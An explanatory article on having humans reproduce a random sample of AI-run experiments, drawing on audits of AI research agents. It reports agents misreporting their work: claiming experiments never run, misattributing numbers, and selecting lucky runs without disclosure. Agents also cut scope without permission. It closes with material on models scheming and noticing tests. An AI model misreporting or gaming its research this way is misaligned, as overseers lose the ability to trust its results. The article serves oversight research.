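# Independent human reproduction of a random sample of AI-run experiments

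## What does it mean to have people redo a random sample of AI-run experiments?

Independent human reproduction of a random sample is a proposed safeguard for research done by AI. An AI agent, meaning a language model that can write code, run it and act on the output over many steps, can now take a research question from a person and return a finished experiment with a written conclusion. Under the proposal, the organisation running such agents picks some of their experiments at random, and human researchers redo them. How often the human and AI results agree is evidence about the experiments that were not redone.

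In this proposal, an experiment is AI-run if an AI agent designs the details, writes and runs the code, and reports the result, while a person at most sets the question and accepts the answer. A study designed by a researcher who has an AI assistant write some of the code doesn't qualify, though plenty of real work falls between these two cases.

Suppose a laboratory's agents finish 1,000 experiments a month. Reading every report at fifteen minutes each would take 250 hours, more than one person's working month, and reading a report is a weak test of it. So the laboratory lists every finished experiment, uses a random number generator to pick 60, and has its researchers redo them. Each experiment has a 6% chance of selection, regardless of who commissioned it or how convincing its report looks.

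Statisticians call the list the sampling frame, and the 60 results support conclusions only about experiments on it. If the staff log only the experiments they intend to use, the sample will leave out abandoned ones, including any whose mistakes led someone to give up on a good idea.

### Three depths of reproduction

"Redoing" an experiment can mean very different amounts of work. Suppose that in one of the 60 experiments, a researcher asked an agent whether removing duplicate reviews from the training data helps a small language model sort customer reviews into positive and negative. The agent trained the model five times with the duplicates and five times without them, using a different random seed each time. The seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. Accuracy on reviews held back for testing averaged 88% with the duplicates and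 90% without them. The agent concluded that removing duplicates improves accuracy.

The conclusion is wrong because the agent's script removed duplicates from the test reviews as well as the training reviews. Very short reviews such as "ok" repeat most often and are the hardest to classify, so the models trained without duplicates had an easier test. The agent did not notice this, so its report does not mention it.

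A **re-run** executes the original code on the original data again. The researcher runs the agent's scripts with the same seeds and gets the same results, 88% and 90%. This rules out an invented figure or a number copied from the wrong file. But the mistake is in the code, so the re-run repeats it.

Even this shallow check needs a good execution record, meaning the code, logs, settings and output files from the experiment. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys published systems that automate some or all of the research process. Of the 24 that actually run, 83% came with code, but only 38% came with the seeds or execution traces a person would need to reproduce a run. These figures describe public releases, and a laboratory can keep much fuller records of its own agents than it would publish.

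In a **re-implementation**, the researcher writes new code from the description of the experiment, without using the original code. The description says to remove duplicates from the training data, so the researcher does that, leaves the test reviews unchanged, and finds 88% in both conditions. Comparing the two programs then shows why the results differ. The gap could also have disappeared because the description omitted a setting or the researcher made a mistake. A failed reproduction of a correct result is a false alarm, and someone has to rule that out before counting an error against the agent.

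**Replication with new data** tests the same claim on new data, other models or other tasks. Here the researcher might try film reviews and a larger model. The replication can fail even if the original experiment was run flawlessly, because the benefit might exist only for customer reviews. In that case the agent would have overclaimed, meaning it stated a stronger conclusion than its results support.

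"Reproduction" can mean any of the three, so a report that "54 of 60 experiments reproduced" is hard to interpret unless it specifies which one was done. If the laboratory had only re-run the experiments, the duplicates experiment would be among the 54.

"Independent" also means that the person redoing the work should not use the original code, have a stake in the result, or rely on the AI system that produced it. A re-run uses the original code by definition, so it is independent only in the weaker sense that someone else ran it. A researcher whose next project assumes that removing duplicates helps, for instance, has a stake in the result. A researcher who asks the same model to write the new script may get one that handles the test reviews the same way, so the two scripts could agree because they share a mistake.

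That last condition looks the hardest to meet. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of how its own staff work, reports that in mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth of coding agents a day at list prices. Independent reproduction would mean asking these people to work for days at a time without the tools they now use for most things.

### What the redoing is for

A laboratory might want to know its error rate, the share of experiments in a defined set whose reported result or conclusion is wrong. To estimate it, the researchers have to draw the sample at random from a complete list. They have to reproduce all 60 experiments to the same depth and use the same definition of an error throughout, and nobody may swap an awkward experiment for an easier one. If six of the 60 turn out wrong, the best estimate is that about 100 of the month's 1,000 experiments are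 wrong. For this purpose, it hardly matters which six were wrong or whether the answer arrives a few weeks late.

Catching individual errors is a different aim, and a purely random sample serves it poorly. If 100 of the 1,000 experiments are wrong, a random sample of 60 will contain about six of them and miss the rest. A laboratory with this aim would do better to have its researchers redo the experiments behind its largest decisions, such as the recipe for the next big training run, and to require the results before it decides. The argument for keeping some randomness is that it discourages carelessness. When nobody can predict which experiments people will redo, carelessness is risky in all of them, provided that a failed reproduction has consequences for whoever can change how the work is done.

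Some of the interest in having people redo experiments comes from concern about the researchers more than the experiments. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) compares the arrival of AI agents in science to the move from workshop to factory, with scientists who once carried a question through to a conclusion now supervising a pipeline. Jeannot, a computer scientist at the French institute Inria, worries that researchers will stop understanding the results they put their names to, and that students will no longer pick up from their supervisors a feel for when a result is trustworthy. The essay argues by analogy and contains no measurements, but the worry is reasonable. If redoing experiments is a remedy, the main design question is who redoes them. The 60 experiments should be shared among the whole research staff, starting with the people who will build on the results. A re-run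 that takes one command would presumably teach them very little.

One programme can serve all these purposes, though not equally well. An unbiased error rate requires reproduction by someone with no stake in whether removing duplicates helps, but if the goal is understanding, the team about to rely on the result should redo the experiment. Selecting important experiments more often distorts the estimated error rate unless the laboratory records each experiment's chance of selection and corrects for it. If a laboratory has not decided which purpose comes first, it will probably resolve these conflicts by doing whatever is most convenient.

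### Why the idea arises now

Until recently there were not many AI-run experiments to sample from. The clearest public figure on how that has changed comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released in September 2026. Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) dates the measurement to August and gives the definition of "leads" as "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", with a human who supervises, corrects the course and approves the output. On the same scale, which the research group Epoch AI devised, more than 90% of the work is at the level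 "AI collaborates" or higher.

The "leads" category is the nearest public equivalent to AI-run experiments, but it is only a rough match. It covers all kinds of research and development work, and the supervising human may do more than accept a result. The category also doesn't specify how closely anyone checks the work. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can approve work in this category without understanding it.

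Volume has grown quickly too. In OpenAI's research organisation, the total running time of agents was below total human labour until June 2026. By mid-August it had reached 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, and the number of experiments per active experimenter was at its highest since tracking began in January 2025, though the company notes that its computing capacity also grew a good deal over that period. At Anthropic, interactive agent hours outnumbered employees' hours by 6 to 1 in August, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). The two ratios count different things, and an agent's hour is not equivalent to a person's, so they do not show which company has automated more. Wilmers and colleagues also estimated that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Staff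 have responded by building tools to monitor the agents.

Some researchers say they now read little of the code that models write. Daniel Selsam, who has worked at OpenAI for almost five years, published a *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), which is mainly about how models increasingly recognise when people are watching them. In a passage that Bodkin and colleagues quote, Selsam adds that human researchers are becoming less able and less willing to treat model-driven work as truly their own, and says, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Bodkin and colleagues also quote an OpenAI researcher, posting as roon, who describes having no real choice but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first one wrote, and who recalls that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

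These remarks come from only two people, both at the same company, but a different kind of evidence points the same way. Bodkin and colleagues examined leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found more code coming in and fewer human review comments per line. Comment rates were far lower for automated accounts.

OpenAI's own data show that people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Over half of the successful tasks in the range of four to eight human hours needed at least one human intervention, so agents are evidently not working unwatched for days. But an intervention shows only that a person noticed the agent going off course. In the duplicates experiment there was nothing to notice, because the scripts ran, the numbers looked plausible, and the answer was the one most people would have expected.

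The same limit applies to the management style these companies are moving towards. In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, described a coming stage in which hundreds or thousands of agents run and people "monitor by exception", a phrase that Bodkin and colleagues cite. People who monitor this way focus on work that already looks wrong. A random sample also includes work that looks fine, and without one a laboratory has no measure of how much of that work is bad.

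The pressure on human attention is unlikely to ease soon. The evaluation group METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, in large part because of help from AI, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Outsiders cannot examine most of the basis for that estimate because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders trying to redo a laboratory's experiments would face the same obstacle, because the execution records are at least as sensitive.

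### The nearest published proposal

Random sampling of AI research output has already appeared in one detailed plan. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for following how far AI has taken over AI research and whether human oversight is keeping pace. Their ninth metric, "oversight effectiveness retrospectives", is about defects. A company would take randomly selected subsets of its AI-generated output, for example pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code), analyses of experimental data, and logs of how a training run was monitored. For each item it would record:

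- whether a human reviewed it, in what way, and how much AI helped with the review
- what defects came to light and how severe they were
- when they came to light: during review, after review but before the output went into use, or later

The company would then report what share of outputs were defective and how long the defects took to find, broken down by severity. Chan and colleagues interpret a rising defect rate as a sign that the need for oversight is growing faster than actual oversight.

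They rate the metric's feasibility as low to moderate, and it takes the most effort of the metrics they recommend to companies for tracking oversight. Deciding what counts as a defect is fairly easy for code but much harder for a scientific result, where competent people disagree and a flaw may surface years later. Much output is part human and part AI, so someone has to label which is which. The metric also depends on the company's existing checks, which may be better at finding human mistakes than AI mistakes.

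Reproduction would help with this last weakness. The ninth metric counts the defects that people find, but it doesn't require anyone to redo the work. A reviewer who reads the report on duplicate reviews sees a sensible method, a tidy comparison and a conclusion that fits the numbers. Unless that reviewer also checks how the script treats the test reviews, the experiment is counted as sound. A company that already collected the metric would have much of what reproduction needs, including the labelling, the random draw and an agreed scale of severity. It could then have people re-implement some of the sampled analyses and compare the defects they found with those its reviewers had found, to see how much its reviewers miss.

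In these sources, no laboratory says that it has people redo a random sample of its AI-run experiments. OpenAI's description of its research process includes no such scheme, and neither Chan and colleagues nor Bodkin and colleagues report one at other laboratories. The audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would select some work at random, but the auditors would question the researchers about it rather than redo the experiments. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They could redo experiments if given the time, but their stated duties are to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor metrics. There is no direct trial of the practice yet, so the evidence has to come from related work on audits of AI-written research, replication projects in human science, sampling theory and how people learn.

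## What goes wrong in experiments run by AI?

The direct evidence comes mainly from audits in which a person or a program compares a paper written by an AI agent with the execution record behind it. Most of these auditors did not redo the experiments. They could catch an agent misreporting what it did, but they could miss a badly designed experiment that was reported accurately.

### 135 papers on open problems

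Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave nine AI agents the same 15 research problems and graded the resulting 135 papers. The problems came from ten scientists in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, most of them current or former staff of US Department of Energy laboratories. Each scientist proposed a follow-up to one of their own papers that, as far as they knew, nobody had published, and listed what a successful follow-up had to contain. An agent received the original paper with its code and data, ran whatever experiments it chose, and submitted a new paper with its own code and logs.

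The agents worked under generous conditions, so haste and undisclosed grading rules are unlikely to explain their failures. They had internet access, no time limit, and hardware chosen in consultation with the scientists, including a machine with eight high-end GPUs for six of the problems. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it, up to five times, so that it could check and improve its work. The instructions also stated the grading criteria, including that every number in the paper must trace back to a log entry.

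Another AI model, GPT-6 Astra, graded each paper four times, examining it together with its code and logs. Each time, it answered one list of questions about integrity, such as whether the method in the paper matched the code, and another about the scientific content. An item passed only if at least three of the four gradings passed it. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. On integrity alone, 21 papers passed, all from three agents.

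| Agent | Papers passing every integrity item (of 15) | Papers passing at least 90% of items (of 15) | Share of integrity items passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 59.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 57.4% |
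| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 0 | 54.4% |

A single failed item was enough to fail a paper, but this strict pass mark explains only a little of the total of 114. With the pass mark at 90%, which allows roughly one failure per paper, ten more papers pass. The six agents at the bottom of the table failed between a third and almost half of their items.

The most common problem, found in 90 papers, was a mismatch between the paper and its code. In 85 papers, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work it had not done. Many papers had more than one of these problems. The duplicates experiment described earlier would count as a mismatch, because its script did more than the report mentioned.

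Many of the mismatches look small. The grader noted, for example, that one agent reported 400 passes through the training data when its logs recorded 320, and another reported ten random seeds when it had run nine. A third described a term in its physical model that the final simulation never applied, which could matter much more. Blatant cheating was rare. Only two papers presented results as computed when the agent had typed them into the program. Agents used held-out data during development in 23 papers, which is more worrying because tuning a method on its test data makes it look better than it is.

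Lee and colleagues also read the working logs of 64 randomly chosen submissions to see how the failures arose. In 58 of them, the agent had accepted the results of its own checks too easily. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but its launch script left out one of the settings. It then built its completion check from the launch script's list instead of from the plan. The check showed 41 of 41 runs as complete, although four planned experiments had never started, and the agent kept relying on it in later reviews.

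In 34 of the 64, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and carried on. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that its method had missed a target and that the method did worse on all three materials chosen to test transfer, then wrote the paper around those results instead of working further on the method. This is poor persistence, but a reader can at least see the shortfall. In 21, the agent reduced the work without permission, by running fewer experiments or making an easier comparison.

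In 128 of the 135 submissions, files or records that the instructions had asked for were also missing or inadequate. These included plans time-stamped before the evaluation runs, training logs for each seed, and lists of what the agent had attempted. Since asking the agent for these records did not work, anyone hoping to reproduce AI-run experiments would probably have to make the surrounding software save them automatically.

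### Invented numbers and misplaced numbers

A reported number is fabricated if no run produced it. If a run did produce it but the agent reported it for the wrong experiment, metric or run, "misattribution" is a better word, though people often call both kinds of failure fabrication. Either one makes a paper fail the integrity check.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, tried to separate the two using the papers and files that Lee and colleagues had released. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. For each number, an annotator saw the surrounding text and the three best matches from the agent's result files, and could also search the other files. The annotator decided whether the number had the right source, had only a wrong source, or did not appear in the files.

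Of the 256 numbers, 45 were settings or other non-results. Of the remaining 211, 158 had the right source, 47 had only a wrong source, and 6 were nowhere in the files, which left 53 unsupported. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that looked easy to trace. After correcting for that, 81% of unsupported results had a wrong source. The corrected figures also imply that between a quarter and a third of all the results in these papers lacked proper support.

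Some of the numbers attributed to the wrong source would change a reader's conclusion. In one paper, an agent reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new quantum method, but in the files that score belongs to the baseline the method was supposed to improve on. In other papers, agents reported a standard deviation as an error, or the result from a single seed as the average of three.

The 81% is weaker evidence against invention than it appears, however, because an agent's files can contain thousands of numbers, and a made-up figure may match one of them by accident. Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured how often this happens while testing their software. They changed the final digits of numbers from the papers, so that the new values were certainly wrong, and searched the files for them. About 88% of the altered values turned up. So if an agent had invented a plausible number, an annotator would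 usually have found it attached to something else and labelled it a wrong source.

One of the 47 may be a coincidence. An agent reported that its method multiplied the number of quantum operations by 1.57, but the matching number in its files was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds. Better evidence for misattribution comes from mistakes such as reporting a baseline's score in place of the new method's, or a standard deviation in place of an error. These look like slips in copying from a crowded results file. Nobody has counted how many of the 47 are such mistakes.

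A number missing from the files was not necessarily invented. Some of the six missing numbers came from earlier publications, and others look like quantities that the agent calculated while writing and never saved. This evidence doesn't show how often these agents fabricate numbers, so "unsupported" is the safer word. The labels also cover only numbers. The 68 papers in which agents claimed work they had not done are a separate problem. If an agent reports running ten seeds when it ran nine, that statement is false regardless of where its averages came from.

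The distinction matters most when a laboratory chooses a remedy. Copying mistakes are easy to fix by having software insert the numbers from the result files, so that the agent never retypes them. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, did this for some of the tables in their system's papers and found that it greatly reduced transcription errors. The same fix would not stop an agent from describing experiments it never ran.

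### Flaws that a correct number can hide

An agent can report every number accurately and still mislead its readers. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) looked for four ways this can happen in two automated research systems, in an audit that Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, summarise:

- **Benchmark choice.** The system tests its method on a dataset where good results come easily. One of the two systems leaned towards easier datasets when its instructions listed the best published score for each. The other mostly took whichever datasets came first in the list.
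- **Data leakage.** Information from the test data finds its way into the building of the model, so the test no longer measures performance on unseen cases. While checking for this, the auditors found a related problem: both systems sometimes swapped the data they had been given for a small subset or for data they had generated themselves, and did not always disclose it.
- **Metric misuse.** Where several measures of success are available, the system reports the flattering one. The auditors saw no sign of intent here, but the choice of measure could depend on the order in which the instructions listed them.
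- **Selecting results afterwards.** The system tries many versions and keeps the one with the best test score. To check for this, the auditors reversed the test scores of five candidates, so that those with the worst training results appeared to do best on the test. Both systems' choices shifted towards those candidates.

Selection after the fact is the easiest of the four to underestimate, because every number is real. Suppose an agent trains the same model 20 times, changing only the random seed, and accuracy averages 88% with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of the 20 runs will typically be near 90%. If the agent compares that run with the 88% average, it will find an improvement of about two points, even though only the random seed changed.

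Very little of this is visible in a finished paper. Luo and colleagues asked an AI auditor to identify which of a set of AI-run projects contained a flaw. It was right 53.7% of the time from the manuscript alone, barely better than chance, and 81.5% of the time when it also had the execution record. Some of the flaws were planted, and those may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. A human expert might also get more out of a manuscript than this auditor did. Still, the gap is a strong argument for keeping complete records, although the auditor was wrong almost one time in five even with them.

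Selective reporting also turned up in a study closer to the work of an AI laboratory. Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), written for Epoch AI, describes early results from InnovationEval, a test of whether agents can improve machine-learning methods. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, agents launched many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained once Owen removed the selection that the task did not allow. The transcripts show that the agents knew what they were doing, which makes this harder to excuse than copying a number from the wrong line.

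The integrity check in *Into the Unknown* found far less selective reporting. Items about it failed only 5% of the time, against 52% for items about whether the paper matched the code. Perhaps those tasks gave agents less reason to pick favourable runs. The AI grader may also be bad at noticing selective reporting, because it has to work out which runs an agent left out of the paper, and many of the agents kept no proper list of their attempts.

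Some AI research systems select results by design. Miyai and colleagues at the University of Tokyo built one that starts from a published paper and its code. It makes up to 50 attempts to modify the method so that the results beat the original, and writes a paper only once they do. Its developers accept that some of the gains may be luck and might not hold on other datasets. They also list fabricated descriptions, and the difficulty of detecting them, among the risks they met during development.

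The same team found that a good review score did not show that a paper's claims were true. They generated 18 papers from three published ones and had an AI reviewer score them. They chose one paper for each original after a team member who knew the field had examined the text, results and code. For one original, the chosen paper scored 6, while others scored 6.25 and 6.5. When the team read those higher-scoring papers closely, they found more false numbers and claims in them than in the chosen one.

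### How much the rates depend on the model, the judge and the task

Early systems often failed in more obvious ways. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) evaluated the AI Scientist, an automated research system from the company Sakana, and found that five of its 12 proposed experiments failed because of coding errors. Liu and colleagues reported that four of the seven papers it produced contained wrong or invented numbers. Later systems were not obviously more trustworthy. On MLR-Bench, a 2025 test of open-ended machine-learning research, coding agents gave fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases examined.

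By 2026, models differed greatly in how often they passed the integrity check. Given the same problems and instructions, GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of 15 papers, while six other agents passed on none. A single pass rate for "AI research" therefore means little, and last year's rate may be a poor guide to this year's agents.

That ranking is open to doubt because GPT-6 Astra was also the grader, but two checks by Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's lead is not just due to bias in the grading. They had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, and it also found the fewest integrity failures in papers by the OpenAI agents and the most in those by the three open-weight models (ones that anyone can download).

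The other check used a program with no AI model in it. The program certifies a number only if it finds the same value in the agent's result files next to words that match the paper's description, and only if slightly altered values do not match equally well. The human annotators agreed with the program on 78 of 85 certified numbers. It certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, and between 8% and 17% for each of the other seven agents. These are minimum figures, because the program misses most correctly sourced numbers, but its miss rate was about the same for Sol as for the other agents combined. The evidence for Astra is limited, since the program could check only four of its papers.

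Claude Opus 5.5 is unusual in that its integrity scores are close to Sol's, but the program could certify only 14% of its numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that Opus 5.5 gets the headline results right but is careless with other numbers. The AI grader might miss this because it considers two or three questions about numbers in each paper, mostly about the headline results. Testing this hypothesis would take more hand-labelling.

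Whether a paper passed depended much more on which agent produced it than on how long the agent spent on it. Papers that passed took a median of 2.3 hours and papers that failed took 9.2, but the slow agents were also among the weak ones. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared papers by the same agent, the link between running time and integrity disappeared.

The choice of judge has a large effect on how many papers pass. Of the 30 papers that both judges graded, GPT-6 Astra passed six and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12. They reached the same verdict on 22. Each judge was highly consistent when it graded the same paper again, so random noise doesn't explain the disagreements. Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards agents from Anthropic, its own developer, but the difference was too small in a sample of this size to show whether it favours them. No human expert has reviewed the disagreements, so nobody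 knows which judge is more accurate. Even Opus 5.5 failed 18 of the 30, so an overly strict judge is unlikely to be the only reason for the poor overall result.

The tasks were also harder than much of what a laboratory's agents do every day. Lee and colleagues chose unsolved problems whose solutions would make a publishable paper. An agent has fewer chances to go wrong when it changes one setting in a familiar training script and measures the effect. Other tests deliberately put agents under pressure. Liu and colleagues report that 34.2% of 231 runs of SciIntegrity-Bench, which places agents in research-integrity dilemmas, ended in failure or flawed output. This rate shows how agents behave when tempted, and a laboratory would also need to know how often such temptations arise in its own work.

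Finally, these audits mostly count papers, and each paper has many chances to fail. The 99 papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues put through their program contained 14,577 numbers precise enough to check, or almost 150 each. Human research also does badly on this kind of count. A program called statcheck found at least one inconsistent statistic in about half of the psychology papers it examined. A laboratory that redoes single experiments needs the error rate per experiment, which could be far below the 84% of papers that failed in *Into the Unknown*. A paper can also fail because its author ran nine seeds instead of ten, even though its main conclusion may be right.

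## Which of these errors would redoing the experiment reveal?

Whether a reproduction reveals an error depends mostly on whether redoing the work means repeating the error. A researcher who re-runs the original code repeats every mistake in it. Writing new code avoids those mistakes, but the researcher will probably still use the original dataset and success measure, with any flaws they have.

The table shows which of eight kinds of error each of the three depths of reproduction would reveal. It also includes tracing, a check that requires less work: the researcher follows each reported number and each claimed run back to the execution record, without running anything. In the last column, the researcher collects new data and writes new code.

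| Error | Tracing | Re-run | Re-implementation | Replication with new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misattributed number | Yes | Yes, with care over labels | If the true value is clearly different | Rarely |
| Experiment never run | Yes | Usually | Only if the claimed result is wrong | Only if the claimed result is wrong |
| Coding bug | No | No | Usually | Usually, but hard to diagnose |
| Data leakage | No | No | Usually | Usually |
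| Lucky seed | No | Only with new seeds | Yes, with several seeds | Yes, with several seeds |
| Unreported selection | If the record lists every run | No | Sometimes | Usually |
| Overclaimed conclusion | No | No | Rarely | If the new data test the wider claim |
| Measure that does not capture what it is said to capture | No | No | No | Only with a different measure |

Misattributed numbers and experiments that never happened are reporting errors, so the execution record is the best place to look for them. But the researcher has to establish which run each number came from. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that only checking whether a number appears somewhere in the agent's files misses 87–95% of misattributed numbers. In one paper, an agent reported a result of 0.1000, which matches 24 entries in its files, and the best match was a configuration setting. A re-run regenerates the same files,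 so the researcher has to trace the numbers just as carefully. In a re-implementation, the result will disagree with a misattributed number if the true value is different enough, but the researcher can't tell that a copying mistake was the cause. If the experiment uses new data, researchers don't expect the numbers to match.

An experiment that was never run usually leaves no log, and often no script to re-run. Re-implementing the experiment is a poor way to detect this kind of false report. Suppose an agent falsely reports that it also tested its method on a larger model and that the method worked. A researcher who runs the test may well find that the method does work, which would match the report even though the agent never ran the test. In *Into the Unknown*, claims of work never done were among the most common reasons that papers failed the integrity check, so a laboratory that only compared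 results could miss a lot of misreporting.

With a coding bug, by contrast, the logs are accurate and a re-run repeats the mistake, as in the duplicates experiment. New code exposes the bug unless both programs share it, perhaps because they call the same faulty library.

Re-running an experiment with the same seed also won't reveal that the seed was lucky. In the earlier example of an agent that reports only the best of 20 runs, re-running that seed gives 90% again. New seeds average about 88%, but a single run can easily land a point or two away, so the researcher needs several. New seeds don't reveal every kind of selection. If the agent tried five datasets and reported only the one where its method won, a re-implementation on that dataset will confirm the win. A record of every run the agent launched would show the other four datasets, which is one reason to draw the sample from launched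 runs and not from finished reports.

When an agent overclaims, the experiment itself may be sound. In that case, a re-implementation will reproduce the narrow result and may even make people more confident in the broad conclusion. A careful reader can sometimes catch the overclaim without running anything, by noticing that a conclusion about "language models" rests on one model.

The error in the bottom row is the hardest to reveal. An agent might report that a chatbot has become more honest because it now says "I'm not sure" more often. Every check in the table would confirm the increase. Someone has to ask whether saying "I'm not sure" is a good measure of honesty, and a person could redo the experiment without asking.

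### How much a re-run establishes

In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) manually audited 96 code repositories from AutoSOTA, an automated system that tries to improve on the best published AI models. AI models suggested possible problems for them to check. The code did not match the report in 28 repositories. Separately, running the code reproduced the reported results for 33 repositories.

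Of the 33 repositories that re-ran successfully, eight (24%) had code that did not match the report, compared with 29% of all 96. A successful re-run was therefore almost no evidence that the code did what the report described. In one repository, the evaluation script ran but used a different statistical technique from the one the agent claimed to have used.

Reading the code worked much better. An automated reader that compared the code with the report's claims caught seven of the eight. The published accuracy figures imply that it also wrongly flagged 16 of the 68 repositories without such problems. Even so, a laboratory that plans to re-run experiments should also have someone read the code.

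A failed re-run is also weak evidence that the agent made an error. Most of the failures that Shen and colleagues looked into came from practical obstacles such as broken evaluation scripts and missing datasets. In an image-processing experiment, the reported quality score was 32.24 and the re-run gave 30.66. The file that should have contained the model's weights turned out to be a web page, so only the last stage of the experiment could run. The description matched the code, so counting the difference as an error by the agent would have been wrong. The 96 repositories were also the better half of the collection, since another 92 could not be verified, mostly because data or model weights were unavailable.

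### One leak, four checks

What a reproduction finds depends on how it is done, and data leakage is the clearest example. Suppose a researcher asks an agent whether adding paraphrases to the training data helps a model sort customers' emails into complaints and enquiries. The agent has 10,000 emails and writes a paraphrase of each. It then sets aside 2,000 of the original emails for testing and trains the model on the other 8,000 plus all 10,000 paraphrases.

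The training data now include reworded copies of the 2,000 test emails, with the correct answers attached. Accuracy rises from 84% without the paraphrases to 91% with them, but would have risen by one point without the leak. The agent reports that it "added paraphrases of the training emails" and gained seven points.

**Tracing** does not reveal the leak. The 91% comes from the right log, for the right model and test set. The record does contain evidence of the leak, in the order of two steps in a data-preparation script, but someone tracing numbers has no reason to look there.

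A re-run gives 91% again. Using new seeds won't reveal the error either, and the gain will look stable, because whichever 2,000 emails the script sets aside, their paraphrases stay in the training data.

**A re-implementation** probably exposes the leak. The researcher reads "paraphrases of the training emails", sets the test emails aside before paraphrasing anything, and gets 85%. This shows only that the results differ, which could also be because the researcher's paraphrases are worse than the agent's. To find out, the researcher can delete the 2,000 leaked paraphrases from the agent's training data and run the agent's script again. If accuracy drops to about 85%, the leak caused the difference.

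A researcher could easily miss the leak in two ways, however. One who saves time by starting from the agent's prepared training file will get 91%, even with new code. And if the agent had reported paraphrasing all 10,000 emails before splitting them, a researcher who followed that description faithfully would recreate the leak. So the researcher should start from the raw data and question the description as well as follow it.

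**Replication with new data** reveals the leak if the new emails are used only as the test set. Emails that arrived after the experiment ended cannot have leaked into its training data. The researcher can score both of the agent's trained models on them and will find the gain nearly gone. Both models need to be tested because the new emails may be harder. But a researcher who runs the new emails through the agent's whole pipeline will see the seven-point gain return, because the script will paraphrase them all before splitting them into training and test sets.

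Shen and colleagues found some form of data or label leakage in seven of their 96 repositories. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested for leakage by secretly changing 20% or 30% of the test labels to wrong answers, so that a method that hadn't seen the test labels should score no more than about 80% or 70%. One of the two research systems they tested scored 71% where the limit was 70%. They had to read its code to find the reason, which was that it had used only part of the data. They saw no sign that either system had looked at the test answers. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a project in which scientists caught a leakage problem in time by questioning AI audit agents that had access to saved checkpoints and a history of the work.

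### What a successful reproduction leaves open

An experiment can pass every check in the table and still mislead people about the question they care about. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make this argument about alignment research, which aims to ensure that AI systems do what their developers intend, in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They imagine a laboratory whose AI agents study whether its next model is safe. The laboratory combines the agents' findings into one estimate of the chance that the model is scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the research.

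Part of the problem is that people are poor judges of some of the work. Researchers can't safely give a dangerous model the chance to do serious harm, so they use substitutes such as honesty tests and then judge what the results imply about the model's behaviour in the real world. This judgement has no clear criteria for success, and people can get it systematically wrong. Agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the errors that people approve of. Someone who redoes the experiment can share the misjudgement even if they have no stake in the experiment and write all the code from scratch.

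Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to make mistakes that do not resemble human ones. An agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model can see the name and realise it is being tested. Reviewers could easily miss this because a human colleague would be unlikely to do it. Reproduction could reveal the error even if nobody knew to look for it, an advantage over review that Bowkis and colleagues do not discuss. A researcher who re-implements the test will probably choose a less revealing name, and if the model then behaves differently, the results will disagree. Finding the cause could take a long time, though.

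They also worry about how the laboratory combines results that are individually sound. They imagine ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but share a hidden assumption, such as a particular theory of why models behave as they do. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the laboratory starts at even odds that the model is scheming, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, together they lower the probability to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared assumption is wrong, in which case the papers are no evidence and the probability stays at 50%. The overall probability is then 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 10%.

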